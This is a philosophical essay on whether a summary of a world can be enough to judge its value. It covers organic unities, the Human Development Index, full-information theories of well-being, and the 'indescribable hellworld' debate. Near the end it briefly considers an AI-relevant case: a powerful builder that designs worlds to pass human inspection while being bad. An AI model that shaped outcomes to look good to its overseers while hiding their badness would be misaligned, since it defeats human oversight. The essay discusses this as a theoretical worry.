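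Moore recommended judging a thing's value by imagining that it existed in complete isolation, and a reporter who sees only one town does nearly that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* notes that this method is unreliable if Dancy is right. The article also presents Brown's question about pleasure at someone else's pain. Why should the pain make the pleasure bad, when we could just as well say that the pleasure makes the pain worse? A summariser would need an answer, or at least a convention, to avoid counting the malice twice. If John enjoys Mary's pain, his reporter might lower the value of his pleasure because of her pain, while her reporter lowers the value of her pain because of his pleasure.

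Brown prefers Moore's account because it gives each thing only one value. Fletcher replies that this doesn't make it simpler than Dancy's. Dancy needs three values for A's pleasure, depending on B's attitude, but Moore needs three separate wholes, each with its own value. The reply is convincing for summaries, since a summary has to record B's attitude on either account.

In a sense, we can always restore additivity by choosing different parts. Brown showed this for propositions in 2020, and the virtue example illustrates it. We assign −2 to the statement "this person is not both virtuous and happy", and 0, 2 and 4 to the statements that the person is not both virtuous and unhappy, not both vicious and unhappy, and not both vicious and happy. Exactly three of the four statements are true of any person. For a virtuous and happy person, the last three are true, and their values sum to 6. The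 sums for the other three kinds of person, in the same order, are 4, 2 and 0, as required.

This won't help anyone who wants to divide up the work, because in general nobody can establish that a person is "not both vicious and happy" without considering both facts. Brown concludes that additivity matters only where the parts could exist on their own. The two halves of a painting can be cut apart and hung separately, but if its beauty came from the contrast between them, neither half will have it. Towns can also exist on their own, so additivity is a real assumption about them.

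### Doubts about organic unities

Zimmerman isn't convinced that organic unities exist. If John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10 and the mere fact that he is pleased is worth +5, then on Moore's account, the whole as a whole must contribute another −15. Zimmerman suspects that this −15 might belong to a part we have overlooked, such as Mary's pain or the inappropriateness of John's emotion.

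Zimmerman prefers the explanation that "John is pleased" has no value, not even zero, because it leaves out too much. The pleasure could be innocent or malicious, and we shouldn't welcome or regret it until we know which. If value belongs only to the complete state of John being pleased at Mary's pain, there is no good part for the whole to outweigh, and so no organic unity.

Noah Lemos objected that Zimmerman judges John's pleasure by the larger states it could belong to, when we are supposed to consider it by itself. Zimmerman replied by distinguishing being pleased from being *just* pleased, with nothing appropriate or inappropriate about it. Being just pleased may well be good, but it isn't what happens when John enjoys Mary's pain. This answers the objection for malicious pleasure. Compassion is harder, because the pain someone feels at another's suffering does seem bad even if the compassion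 is good. Zimmerman suggests that the appropriateness of the feeling might be a good part that offsets the badness of the pain, but admits he has no argument for this. He leaves open whether organic unities exist and doubts that much depends on it, since both sides usually agree about the values of the wholes.

If Zimmerman is right, a summariser can still add up the values of individual items, provided that each item is large enough to have a value. The report would have to list "John is pleased at Mary's pain" rather than "John is pleased", which is too small to have one. So even a view that rejects organic unities may require reporters to include context.

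How much context a summary must keep depends on how large the smallest valuable states are. Zimmerman describes an extreme view on which nothing smaller than the entire actual world has a value. On that view a sufficient summary would still exist, because someone who somehow knew the world's value could report it, but nobody could work out that value from valuations of the parts. Zimmerman suspects the truth lies between this view and atomism.

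### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) is a real attempt to summarise how well whole societies are doing. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how to calculate it from life expectancy L, income per person Y in dollars adjusted for local prices, and two measures of schooling:

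- Health index = (L − 20) / (85 − 20)
- Education index = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' mean years of schooling / 15)
- Income index = (ln Y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)
- HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The limits in these formulas put each index on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithm, ln, makes an extra dollar count for less as income rises, and income above $75,000 doesn't count at all. In Benin in 2023, life expectancy was 60.8 years, children could expect 10.4 years of schooling, adults had an average of 3.2, and income was $3,806. The indices were 0.628 for life expectancy, 0.396 for schooling and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515.

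The last step is a geometric mean, which multiplies the three indices and takes the cube root. Before 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which is additive in the sense above, so a rise of 0.3 in the health index raised the HDI by 0.1 whatever the other two were. Critics disliked that a high score on one index could fully make up for a low score on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.633, the same as three scores of 0.633, but a geometric mean of only 0.433.

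Under the new formula, the amount that better health adds to the HDI depends on a society's income and schooling. Separate offices can still report the three indices, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But the change greatly affected how the HDI trades length of life against income. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Martin Ravallion, 2011) calculates this tradeoff for each country.

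We can derive the trade-off from the current formula. One more year of life expectancy raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of itself. One more dollar raises the income index by a fraction of about 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)). The HDI therefore treats a year of life as worth about

Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

dollars of annual income per person. For Benin this is about $340. With the arithmetic mean and the same limits, it would be Y × ln(750)/65, or about $388.

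The two rules diverge much more in the poorest countries. Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about a tenth of income everywhere. Under the geometric mean, the value of a year falls towards zero as income approaches the $100 minimum, because ln(Y/100) falls towards zero. Near that minimum, a few extra dollars raise the income index by such a large proportion that they can offset a large loss of life expectancy.

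Ravallion's figures use 2008 data and the limits in the 2010 report. A year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. If Zimbabwe adopted a policy that raised annual income by $0.52 per person and shortened life expectancy by a year, its HDI would rise. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

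Francisco Rodríguez, defending the HDI for UNDP, argued that such monetary valuations were irrelevant to the index and that it was incorrect even to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for letting its components substitute for each other too freely, which is a complaint about trade-offs. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because anyone who uses the HDI to say which of two societies is doing better accepts its trade-offs for that purpose, whether or not UNDP intended them.

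It is harder to say what should replace them. Ravallion recognised that richer people can and do spend more to live longer, and left open how far an index should reflect this. He proposed using an index that Satya Chakravarty developed. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. A formula's trade-offs can therefore look reasonable when its rankings do not, or the other way round.

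A reader who has only the HDI can't undo the way it trades off health, schooling and income. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global figure rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Many combinations of changes in the three components would produce the same rise, including some in which people's lives got shorter. A reader with the separate figures can apply a different formula, so those figures are sufficient for many more value functions than the HDI is.

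They still leave out whatever UNDP didn't measure. The 2026 report introduces a separate index of how people and nature relate, and countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on it, at 0.62 and 0.61. Someone who cared mainly about that relationship would learn little from a country's HDI.

National averages also hide how unevenly people share in health, schooling and income, so UNDP publishes a version of the HDI that adjusts for inequality. It reduces each index by a fraction A = 1 − g/μ, where g is the geometric mean across people and μ is the ordinary mean. If two people have incomes of 1 and 9, for example, μ is 5 and g is 3, so A is 0.4. The adjustment lowered Nepal's 2023 HDI from 0.622 to 0.437.

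Even the adjusted index can't show whether the same people are badly off in every way. Suppose a society has two people, and on each of the three measures one does well and the other badly. The adjusted index is the same whether one person does badly on everything or the two share the bad results. Counting happy people and virtuous people separately creates the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to record each person's results together. To do that, UNDP would need all the data about each person to come from a single survey, which isn't yet possible in many countries.

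## Whether a reader can judge a world from an account of it

If UNDP managed to record each person's results together, someone in Oslo could read that a particular woman in Benin had three years of schooling and lives on $3,806 a year, but would still have to decide how good or bad that is. The record might be sufficient, but a reader who has no idea what such a life is like could not use the rule that turns the record into a value.

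### The fully informed judge

John Stuart Mill thought that the right judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces a family of theories, called *full-information accounts*, back to this test. They hold that what is good for a person is what that person would want if they knew everything relevant about their options, including what each would be like. What people want now is an unreliable guide because they may lack this knowledge. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to eat it, though they would love it.

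Richard Brandt gave an influential version of the account in 1979, and Peter Railton refined it in 1986. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why it needed refining with the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving hard theorems. The informed self may want to spend the evening on a theorem, but that desire has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want.

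Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls the actual person A and the informed one A+. A+ knows A's history and psychology, all the facts about the world, and every course A's life could take. A+ also reasons and remembers perfectly. Some philosophers think things are valuable because such a judge would value them, a view that *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism. But A+ would be just as useful to a reader who thought A+ only detects value. In either case, it has to be possible to know what A+ is supposed to know.

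### How A+ would find out

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable because A+ has no satisfactory way to get the information.

A+ might start with reports but has to live two lives to say which is better. A report, however long and accurate, conveys what happens in a life but not what living it is like, and A+ needs to know both.

Suppose A+ lives the lives one after another and remembers each. Campbell points out that if all of them include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination has its real effect only the first time. By the tenth life, A+ experiences everything with the memory of nine others. A+ can't sample the life of a contented villager who has never heard of any other way to live this way, because A+ already knows of many others.

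Suppose instead that A+ forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to dreams that seem real while they last and that we recall vividly on waking. Each life now feels to A+ as it would to A, but the judgments A+ makes in different lives may conflict. A+ might find worldly ambition empty while living as a monk, then think the monastery a waste while living as a financier. When the memories return, A+ has yet another outlook, shaped by an experience that no human life contains, and it is unclear why this outlook should overrule the others.

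It is also unclear which version of a person to idealise. In Campbell's example, Susan is fifty, and fully informed versions of her at five, twenty and fifty may want different things for her. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices.

A reader of a summary has only a report, so what Sobel says about reports applies to every reader. The summariser faces the problem with remembering and forgetting, because they have to judge lives before reporting on them.

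Verdicts can also conflict in ordinary life. In another of Campbell's cases, Jackie thinks her life a great success, mainly because of her marriage, and doesn't know that her husband has been sleeping with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and finds the woman's life pitiable. Then she goes home and discovers the truth. She may now decide that her own life isn't pitiable, because it contains friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Perhaps she judged the woman in the film coldly and hastily, or perhaps she is now protecting herself. Campbell calls these questions difficult and doesn't settle them. Anyone who judges a world from an account of it judges from outside, as Jackie did at the cinema, and may judge a life differently from how they would if it were theirs.

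### Judging very different lives

Connie Rosati attacked full-information accounts in a 1995 paper. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, separates two arguments in it. One is that a person's good has to connect with something the person cares about. For example, a man might freely point out his friends' faults. His informed adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, but if the man has none himself, he may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for him. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. This reply helps if the man would like to be kinder, but not if he is happy as he is.

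Rosati also argues that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because your preferences don't depend on which one you eat. It is harder to choose between living as someone who is attuned to other people's feelings and living as someone who stubbornly ignores them, because fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that they had no independent personality on which to base a preference.

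Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. But Rosati does identify a problem that forgetting can't fix, which is that even an adviser who takes the two lives in turn has to compare them from some point of view.

A reader can supply that place by asking a narrower question. Campbell asks how good a life feels on the whole to the person living it, which he calls satisfaction. His A+ ranks lives by satisfaction, not by which one A+ would prefer. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and A+ could report this without wanting that life for anyone. Campbell expects different judges who relive the same experiences to agree, because the satisfaction is already in the experiences. This largely answers Rosati if the reader cares only about satisfaction. A reader who also cares whether Jackie's marriage is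 real needs a judge who can weigh that against how she feels, which brings back Rosati's problem.

### Judges who are roughly right

Sobel's argument also depends on A+ never making a mistake. That requirement is fair against anyone who defines a person's good as what A+ would want, because A+ then cannot be mistaken about it. But a reader who treats A+ as a good source of information can tolerate small or rare mistakes.

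Requiring a judge who never errs would rule out too much. One could try to strengthen Sobel's argument with Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. If lives can be arbitrary programs, no procedure will correctly sort them all into good and bad. But any moral theory on which it matters what a program does would face the same difficulty, including one that forbids switching off conscious software. The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever. A life that must end within a known number of steps can in principle be run to its end, so the theorem is a problem only for judgements about lives or worlds without such a limit.

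Campbell asks for a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. A+ compares the lives two at a time. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one point for each that is too close to call. Suppose X is slightly more satisfying than Y, and Y slightly more than Z, and that A+ can tell only X and Z apart. X gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2, and Z gets 0 + 1 = 1. The scores put all three in the right order, although A+ could detect only one of the differences directly.

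This works in general if all lives lie on a single scale and A+ detects every difference above a fixed size. Any life clearly worse than Y is then also clearly worse than X, and any life clearly better than X is also clearly better than Y. X therefore never scores lower than Y, though they may tie.

The method fails if some lives are on a par, in Chang's sense, because their scores then depend on which other lives we compare them with. Suppose a quiet life and an adventurous one are on a par, and we add a slightly worse quiet life that is also on a par with the adventurous one. The better quiet life now scores 3 and the adventurous life 2. If we had added a slightly worse adventurous life instead, the scores would have been reversed.

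It may be better to leave such pairs unranked. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) describes a rule that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed for people whose choices vary with the circumstances. One option counts as clearly superior to another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Applied to Sobel's problem, the rule would count the monk's life as better only if A+ never preferred the financier's. Conflicting verdicts would then be evidence that the lives are incomparable, which a summary could report. But a great many lives might go unranked.

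Fumagalli also gives up on full information. He calls the fully idealised theory untenable and argues that people's welfare depends on preferences formed with accurate information and careful judgement, both of which come in degrees. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, drops the hypothetical judge and counts whether people get what they actually desire. This would make a summariser's job much easier, because they could count satisfied desires without knowing what the lives are like. But a world whose rulers had trained everybody to want very little would score highly.

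Tolerating error is riskier for worlds than for single lives. Suppose a judge estimates the value of a million lives and is off by 1 on each. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1,000. If they are all in the same direction, the total is off by a million. A judge who can't appreciate some kind of life will tend to make the same mistake about everyone who lives it, so these errors won't cancel.

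### What a description leaves out

Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary is the standard case for the view that some knowledge comes only from experience. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room. Even if she has studied the physics of colour and read extensive testimony about red, it seems that she won't know what seeing red is like until she sees it. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but a physicalist can still think that Mary's reading left something out.

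The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, applies the idea to choices. In her example, your friends have become vampires and tell you it is fabulous, but when you ask for details, they say that no mere human could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that, for Paul, transformative experiences both teach people what something is like and change what they care about. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent.

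Critics reply that people can imagine unfamiliar experiences by drawing on familiar ones. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood, and someone with a good imagination may get some idea of it from babysitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also reports Nomy Arpaly's point that people overrate their imaginations and so reject testimony that would have informed them. For example, a depressed person's family may not believe how bad the depression is. A reader can fail to learn from an accurate summary for the same reason.

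These replies are weakest for experiences unlike any the reader has had, such as those of a new sense. But a reader may not need to know what an experience is like to know how good it is. In an example from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), everyone who looks into a mystery box has a positive experience that they can't describe. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks because others found it positive isn't choosing based on what the experience is like. Paul also argues that people making important choices about their own lives need to assign the values themselves for the choice to be authentic. That may be right about having a child, but it is much less convincing when a reader is judging a world full of other people, whose lives don't have to express the reader's values.

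A reader has to judge a world mostly from descriptions, since nobody could live all the lives in it. Eight billion lives of seventy years each would take 560 billion years, about forty times the age of the universe. Some of the lives may also belong to minds very unlike ours. Suppose the inhabitants of a world can feel something, Q, that no human could feel. A reader might learn from a summary that they would all accept ten hours of the pain of a burn to avoid one minute of Q. If burns feel about as bad to them as to us, if badness adds up over time, and if their choices reflect how bad things feel, a minute of Q is at least 600 times as bad as a minute of that pain. The reader can then compare how bad Q is with a familiar pain, without knowing what Q is like.

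None of this is available if the sufferers can't express a preference. A commenter on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* imagined a kind of suffering infinitely worse than anything ever felt on Earth. Either only animals and people who can't speak feel it, or it is so intense that it takes away speech and leaves no memory. The world looks almost exactly like ours, and the commenter added that ours might be such a world. The reply was "But you've just described it to us". This is correct, and it supports the idea that propositional knowledge can be enough. Most readers would conclude that W is terrible if an informant they had reason to trust told them that the animals in W suffer like this, even though they couldn't discover it by looking at W.

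### Accounts that change the reader

The discussion so far has assumed that the reader's values stay fixed. Armstrong claims that few descriptions would leave our values roughly unchanged, and the commenter's ten-year lecture only partly supports this. Ten years of almost anything will change a person, so the commenter asked more specifically whether you could hear the whole lecture without your values changing *somewhat* in reaction to its content. Probably nobody could, but changing somewhat is much less than changing fundamentally. The example is also weak evidence about accounts that take an hour to read.

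Another commenter thought the lecture would mainly change instrumental values (what people want as a means to something else) and leave terminal values (what they want for its own sake) unchanged. For example, someone who learns that a favourite food is making them ill may stop wanting it, but they valued their health all along. If the lecture changed only instrumental values, it would be harmless, because such changes are a normal result of learning facts.

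The commenter answered that in many areas people have no terminal values until someone presents them with a problem. They then form some, often depending on the wording, and stick to them. The commenter's example was about Soviet and American journalists visiting each other's countries. In a well-known Cold War survey, Americans were more willing to admit Soviet journalists if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. This shows that the order of questions can change people's answers, but it may not have created a terminal value, because the respondents may have already cared about fairness and needed only a reminder. A single survey also doesn't show that they stuck to their answers.

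The commenter's point is more convincing for unfamiliar worlds. Suppose that in W, pairs of people often merge into a single mind with both their memories. Few readers have a settled view on whether this is good. One accurate summary might call it a union and describe what the new mind can do. Another might mention first that the two original people are gone. Readers of the two summaries could form opposite and lasting views of merging, even though they learned the same facts.

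The reader starts the summary S with the rule f₀ and finishes it with a new rule, f₁. The reader's verdict is f₁(S), which may differ from f₀(S). S may have been sufficient for the reader's original standard, but the reader reaches the verdict using the new one.

### Informing without converting

A summary can change a reader's mind about W by giving the reader information or by changing the standard the reader judges by. To tell which has happened, we can ask the reader to rank the cases in some familiar pairs before and after reading, such as a free but unhappy town and a contented but drugged one. If the ranking changes even though the summary contained no information about those towns, the reader's standard has probably changed.

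The test can give false alarms. An account of W might teach the reader what drugged contentment is like, which is also relevant to the towns, and Paul's examples suggest that learning what something is like often changes what one cares about. Also, not all changes in values are bad. Many people who read the memoirs of escaped slaves came to care about people they had ignored, and a summary written to avoid that change would have left them worse judges.

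Shemmer's work on Railton offers a way to separate acceptable changes from the rest. Suppose your fully informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. That self wants you to convert too, but that alone gives you no reason to. Shemmer requires that the person advised be able, at least in principle, to accept the advice reasonably. If they can't follow the justification themselves, someone they reasonably trust must be able to. What an adviser can reliably convey therefore limits what the adviser can reasonably want for us.

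Under this condition, a summary informs readers without converting them if it changes their standard only in ways they could have justified from their original standard, given the facts. The slave memoirs meet the condition for a reader who already believed that cruelty is wrong but had mistaken ideas about slaves. They may not meet it for a reader who never objected to cruelty, so the condition protects bad values as well as good ones.

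A summariser should explain how the facts bear on things the reader already values, and should give different readers the facts in different orders and wordings to see whether the verdict depends on the presentation. Where readers couldn't grasp an experience without becoming different people, the summariser can report what the inhabitants would give up to have it or avoid it. If the reader's standard still changes, the summariser can give the verdicts under both the old and new standards and label them, as in Armstrong's list of ways to make our values precise.

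Combining the two verdicts would be harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people facing a transformative choice should give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. But here the reader's later self has its values because of the summary. If readers gave their earlier and later selves equal weight, a summariser who could change their values at will would control half of the standard they used to judge the world.

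Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. The man asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. A reader about to start a very long account of a world could take a milder precaution by leaving their rankings of the familiar cases with a friend who won't read the account.

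## Whether every terrible world can be shown to be terrible

Some worlds may be terrible in a way that people would recognise only after their values had changed a great deal. If so, no account could show readers who protect their standards from change that such a world is terrible. Armstrong takes this possibility seriously in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, but argues that an honest informant could always explain at least part of what is wrong with such a world, because the values it violates are ours. The claim that there are no indescribable hellworlds has since become a hypothesis in its own right, and some proposals for making AI safe rely on it.

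### Armstrong's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A hellworld is a world that is very bad by our values.
2. Our values are underdefined and changeable, so saying what they are takes some procedure that starts from facts about us.
3. If W is a hellworld, it violates some value v that the procedure yields, and some part of the procedure yielded v.
4. An honest and able informant, A, can tell us at least roughly what v is and which part of the procedure it came from.
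5. So A can give us at least a partial explanation of why W is bad.

Armstrong mentions several possible procedures, including extracting the values that people keep through all their changes of mind, combining their conflicting values into a consistent whole, and extrapolating their values. The best-known proposal for extrapolation is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Abram Demski describes in *The Pointers Problem* (2021) as what we would think if we were somewhat smarter and better informed and had grown up together for longer.

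Armstrong also makes the argument in reverse. Suppose W is a hellworld, but even a superintelligent A can't indicate, however vaguely, which human value it violates. Since our values don't exist independently of us, it is hard to see how W could violate them. Armstrong calls this case "almost definitionally impossible".

The second step assumes that some procedure is the right one, and an example from Demski casts doubt on this. In it, people believe they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might drop only the explanation and keep all their other values. They might keep only what they never explained by ghosts, such as physical pleasure and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. They wouldn't trust their first reaction, and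 their present values don't clearly favor one answer. A world full of happy people who lie and don't work could be a hellworld under one procedure and quite pleasant under another. The argument still works, because A can go through the procedures one by one, as in Armstrong's list of plausible ways to make our values precise. But A is then explaining why W is bad on a given reading of our values, and W may not be bad on another.

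The third step is weaker than it looks, because a procedure might deliver a single function V that rates whole worlds without containing a list of separate values for W to violate. A could still try to explain a low rating by describing the smallest change that would make W acceptable. In the world of a million towns, that change would be to the 100 miserable ones. But if V depends on millions of features that all interact, there may be no small change to describe. A's only honest explanation would then be V itself and a full account of W, which would be a ground for the verdict but not a summary.

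A commenter asked whether the same argument works for corrigibility, so that if a plan is incorrigible, A can always describe how. The reply was yes, given some definition of corrigibility. This helps to show why the argument seems so hard to resist. If something fails a definition, an able informant can say which part it fails, though the listener may not understand the answer.

### Stating it, explaining it and seeing it

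"W is not indescribable" could mean that A can state that W is terrible, that A can name what makes it terrible, or that A can bring the reader to see that it is terrible. Some of these can be true while others are false, and Armstrong's argument doesn't support them equally.

It easily supports the claim that A can state that W is bad, since A can do so by giving Armstrong's trivial answer. This requires only an informant who knows what W is worth, not a theory of where values come from.

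The argument supports the claim that A can name the ground for condemning a world, in the rough sense Armstrong intends. Suppose the right procedure imagines us learning and reflecting for ten generations, and the tenth condemns W for containing a lot of K, a relation between minds that we currently have no concept of. A can tell us that W violates a value our descendants would form, that this value grew out of our present concern for honesty, and that the change came in about the eighth generation. We would then know roughly where to look, and that K has something to do with deceit. Armstrong allows for this case by granting that our extrapolated values may be indescribable to us now.

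The argument doesn't show that we could come to see that K is bad. To see it, we might have to become like the tenth generation, and we might not want to. Each generation could welcome the changes the next one makes even though the first would be horrified by the tenth, because approving of each small step doesn't commit anyone to approving of all of them together. A procedure that only extracts values we already hold does better, because if W violates one of those values, the reader will recognise it once A has explained the facts.

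Demski's version of the hypothesis, in *The Pointers Problem*, is that for every bad proposal there is an objection that someone could put into words and that would make a human reject the proposal. This is stronger than what Armstrong's argument establishes, because a person might hear that W contains a great deal of K and still accept W. The stronger version matters for schemes in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, since the objection has to persuade the judge. Someone who already trusts A needs much less, because they can reject W on A's word.

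A person can also see that something is bad without being able to explain why in formal language, as one commenter did with certain works of art. This is a fair point about art, because a critic who can't explain what is wrong with a work can still show it to a friend. It is less useful for worlds, which nobody can walk around in the same way, although A could show the reader a few well-chosen scenes.

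The same commenter compared indescribable hellworlds to the true statements that, by Gödel's theorem, a formal system can't prove. Armstrong said he feared just that and was trying to find out whether the idea made sense. The comparison is looser than it seems, because Gödel's theorem concerns one fixed set of axioms, and an informant isn't limited to any particular set. The unprovable statements are also typically about infinitely many numbers. If W is finite and some definite calculation gives its value, carrying out the calculation proves the verdict, though the proof may be far too long for anyone to read.

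### Steiner's defence

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, defended the hypothesis in December 2022. Steiner pictures an indescribable hellworld as a world that is bad even though it looks fine, both at first and on closer inspection, and people find nothing wrong with it when they think about it abstractly or build tools to help them inspect it. Steiner thinks anyone who finds this plausible has probably misunderstood what badness is.

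The defence is a reply to Moore's open-question argument. Moore held that for any natural property offered as a definition of goodness, such as being pleasant, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. If "good" just meant "pleasant", that would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. Steiner replies that a question is open only if either answer could be correct. If the proposed standard is the approval of all human judgement, cleverness and reflection put together, the question is open only if some world could win that approval and still be bad. Such a world would be an indescribable hellworld. Steiner treats these worlds as something like a reductio of Moore's argument.

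This shows what is at stake, but it won't persuade an opponent. People once reasonably wondered whether water was H₂O, though on the usual view of such identities it couldn't have been anything else. So a question can be open to everyone who understands it even though only one answer is possible. A follower of Moore can therefore keep the question open without believing in indescribable hellworlds. Someone who thinks that goodness doesn't depend on us may believe in them, and won't regard them as a reductio of any view.

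Steiner also suggests that doubt about whether a world is bad limits how hellish it can be, just as harder choices matter less, because a preference that can't influence one's choices must be weak. This is right when a choice is hard because the options are nearly equal, but not when the chooser is missing something. Choosing between two sealed boxes is as hard as a choice can be, yet it matters enormously if one of them holds a bomb. A believer in indescribable hellworlds thinks that we are missing something, so the argument from hard choices doesn't count against their view.

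Steiner mainly argued against the opposite idea, the *indescribable heavenworld*, which would seem weird and bad however long we inspected it and thought about it, yet be the best world there could be. Some people worry that if we judge the far future by our present preferences, we might block something wonderful that we are too limited to appreciate. Steiner answers that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that would make sense to us, perhaps only after long thought or with the help of tools whose logic we can follow. If it still seems awful after all that, we have probably made a mistake.

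The word "probably" makes this claim much easier to defend than one about what is possible. Suppose that among all the worlds that look terrible after every inspection, one in a hundred is secretly a heaven and the rest are as bad as they look. Then it makes sense to avoid them all unless each heaven is good enough to outweigh 99 disasters, and we can see this without settling the nature of value. A commenter who disagreed with Steiner about almost everything else granted that the mere possibility that an exotic world is good gives us no reason to think it is. The same reasoning helps less with hellworlds, because if a powerful builder has designed worlds to pass our tests, passing them is poor evidence that a world is good.

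Steiner's confidence rests on a view of values set out a year earlier in *Goodhart*. Steiner denies that people have one set of true values. Someone who knew the exact state of your brain could still describe your wants in several ways, and more than one description might be acceptable. These descriptions agree about ordinary choices but disagree about very strange worlds. Steiner says the whole notion of human preferences breaks down in those worlds, and that there is no hidden heaven to find there. By the same reasoning, they shouldn't hide a hell either. Steiner adds that the breakdown is itself bad, which is best understood as a preference we have now for avoiding such worlds. A reader pointed out that every available future may be strange to some degree, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies, so avoiding strangeness may not always be possible.

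### Can our own values outrun us?

Several of Steiner's readers objected. One said that we haven't figured out ethics and that nature need not make sense to us. The reply in the comments was that ethics differs from physics. A physicist can be wrong about something out in the world, and it is easy to invent a physics too complicated for any human mind to grasp. But people change their minds about ethics because they live and grow, and on this view it makes no sense to suggest that the true ethics is too complicated for us.

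The best point in the exchange is the objector's rejoinder that we may be unable to follow what a standard implies even when the standard comes from us. People made up the rules of chess, and the rules fit on a page. Yet in some endgames with only seven pieces, one side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves to do it. A computer can verify that the other side is lost and that every legal defence fails, but even very strong players can't see what most of the winning moves are for, and nobody has a shorter explanation. A world could be terrible by our values in the same way that a position is lost by the rules of chess. A could then state the verdict and name the ground, and the reader still couldn't see why the world was terrible.

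Another commenter disputed the idea that human agreement offers much protection. In the commenter's example, a single gene makes a tiny difference to brain chemistry, and this alone determines what people think, after full reflection, about the characters they imagine. One population concludes that imagined people matter morally, and so alters everyone's mind so that no one can imagine people. The other thinks that imagined people don't matter and finds the alteration repugnant. Each population would find the other's ideal world terrible, although their members are almost identical.

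Both worlds can be described, since A could tell either population in a sentence what the other has done. But the example does show that a procedure for working out our values may be extremely sensitive to its starting point. If so, an informant who is slightly wrong about us could be completely wrong about W, and a small margin of error in a summary's facts about W wouldn't reliably limit the error in its verdict. The commenter added that the people alive today are a tiny part of all the people who have lived, and a far tinier part of all possible human minds, so it isn't very comforting if they all agree.

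The commenter who objected that later standards overturn earlier ones gave an example about fruit, adapted slightly here. Suppose Alice has eight apples and wants as much fruit as possible. Somebody takes three, and she thinks she is worse off. But those three had worms in them, which Alice has never learned to notice or mind. Once she learns, she is glad they are gone. The commenter thought that the earlier Alice would regard the later Alice's world as stupid, even a hellworld, but that she should still make the transition and say "oops". The commenter also thought that anyone certain they would never have to say "oops" would be closed-minded.

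As it stands, this example supports Armstrong. "There were worms in those apples" is a very short explanation that Alice would probably grasp at once. The example would count against the hypothesis only if the worms mattered for a reason that the earlier Alice couldn't grasp, and it doesn't give one.

One of Steiner's other readers didn't want to leave room for an "oops". This commenter said that strange cases mostly break our evaluations but leave our real preferences intact, and that nothing could make it acceptable to cause a human being's death. If real life turned out to be like a violent video game, the commenter would campaign to protect the characters in the game. Most people hold a few values this way, and those are the best candidates for the invariant values that Armstrong's procedure might extract, so the hypothesis is well supported for worlds that violate them.

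### Bad for them or bad only to us

In this argument, a hellworld violates *our* values, whatever its inhabitants feel about it. A commenter on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* drew a relevant distinction between worlds of suffering and worlds like *Brave New World*.

The hypothesis is easiest to defend for worlds whose inhabitants suffer. Their values may be very alien, and we may never understand what they are missing. But A can connect their values to ours just by telling the reader that nearly all of them would rather never have existed, since most of us care whether people's lives go well by their own standards.

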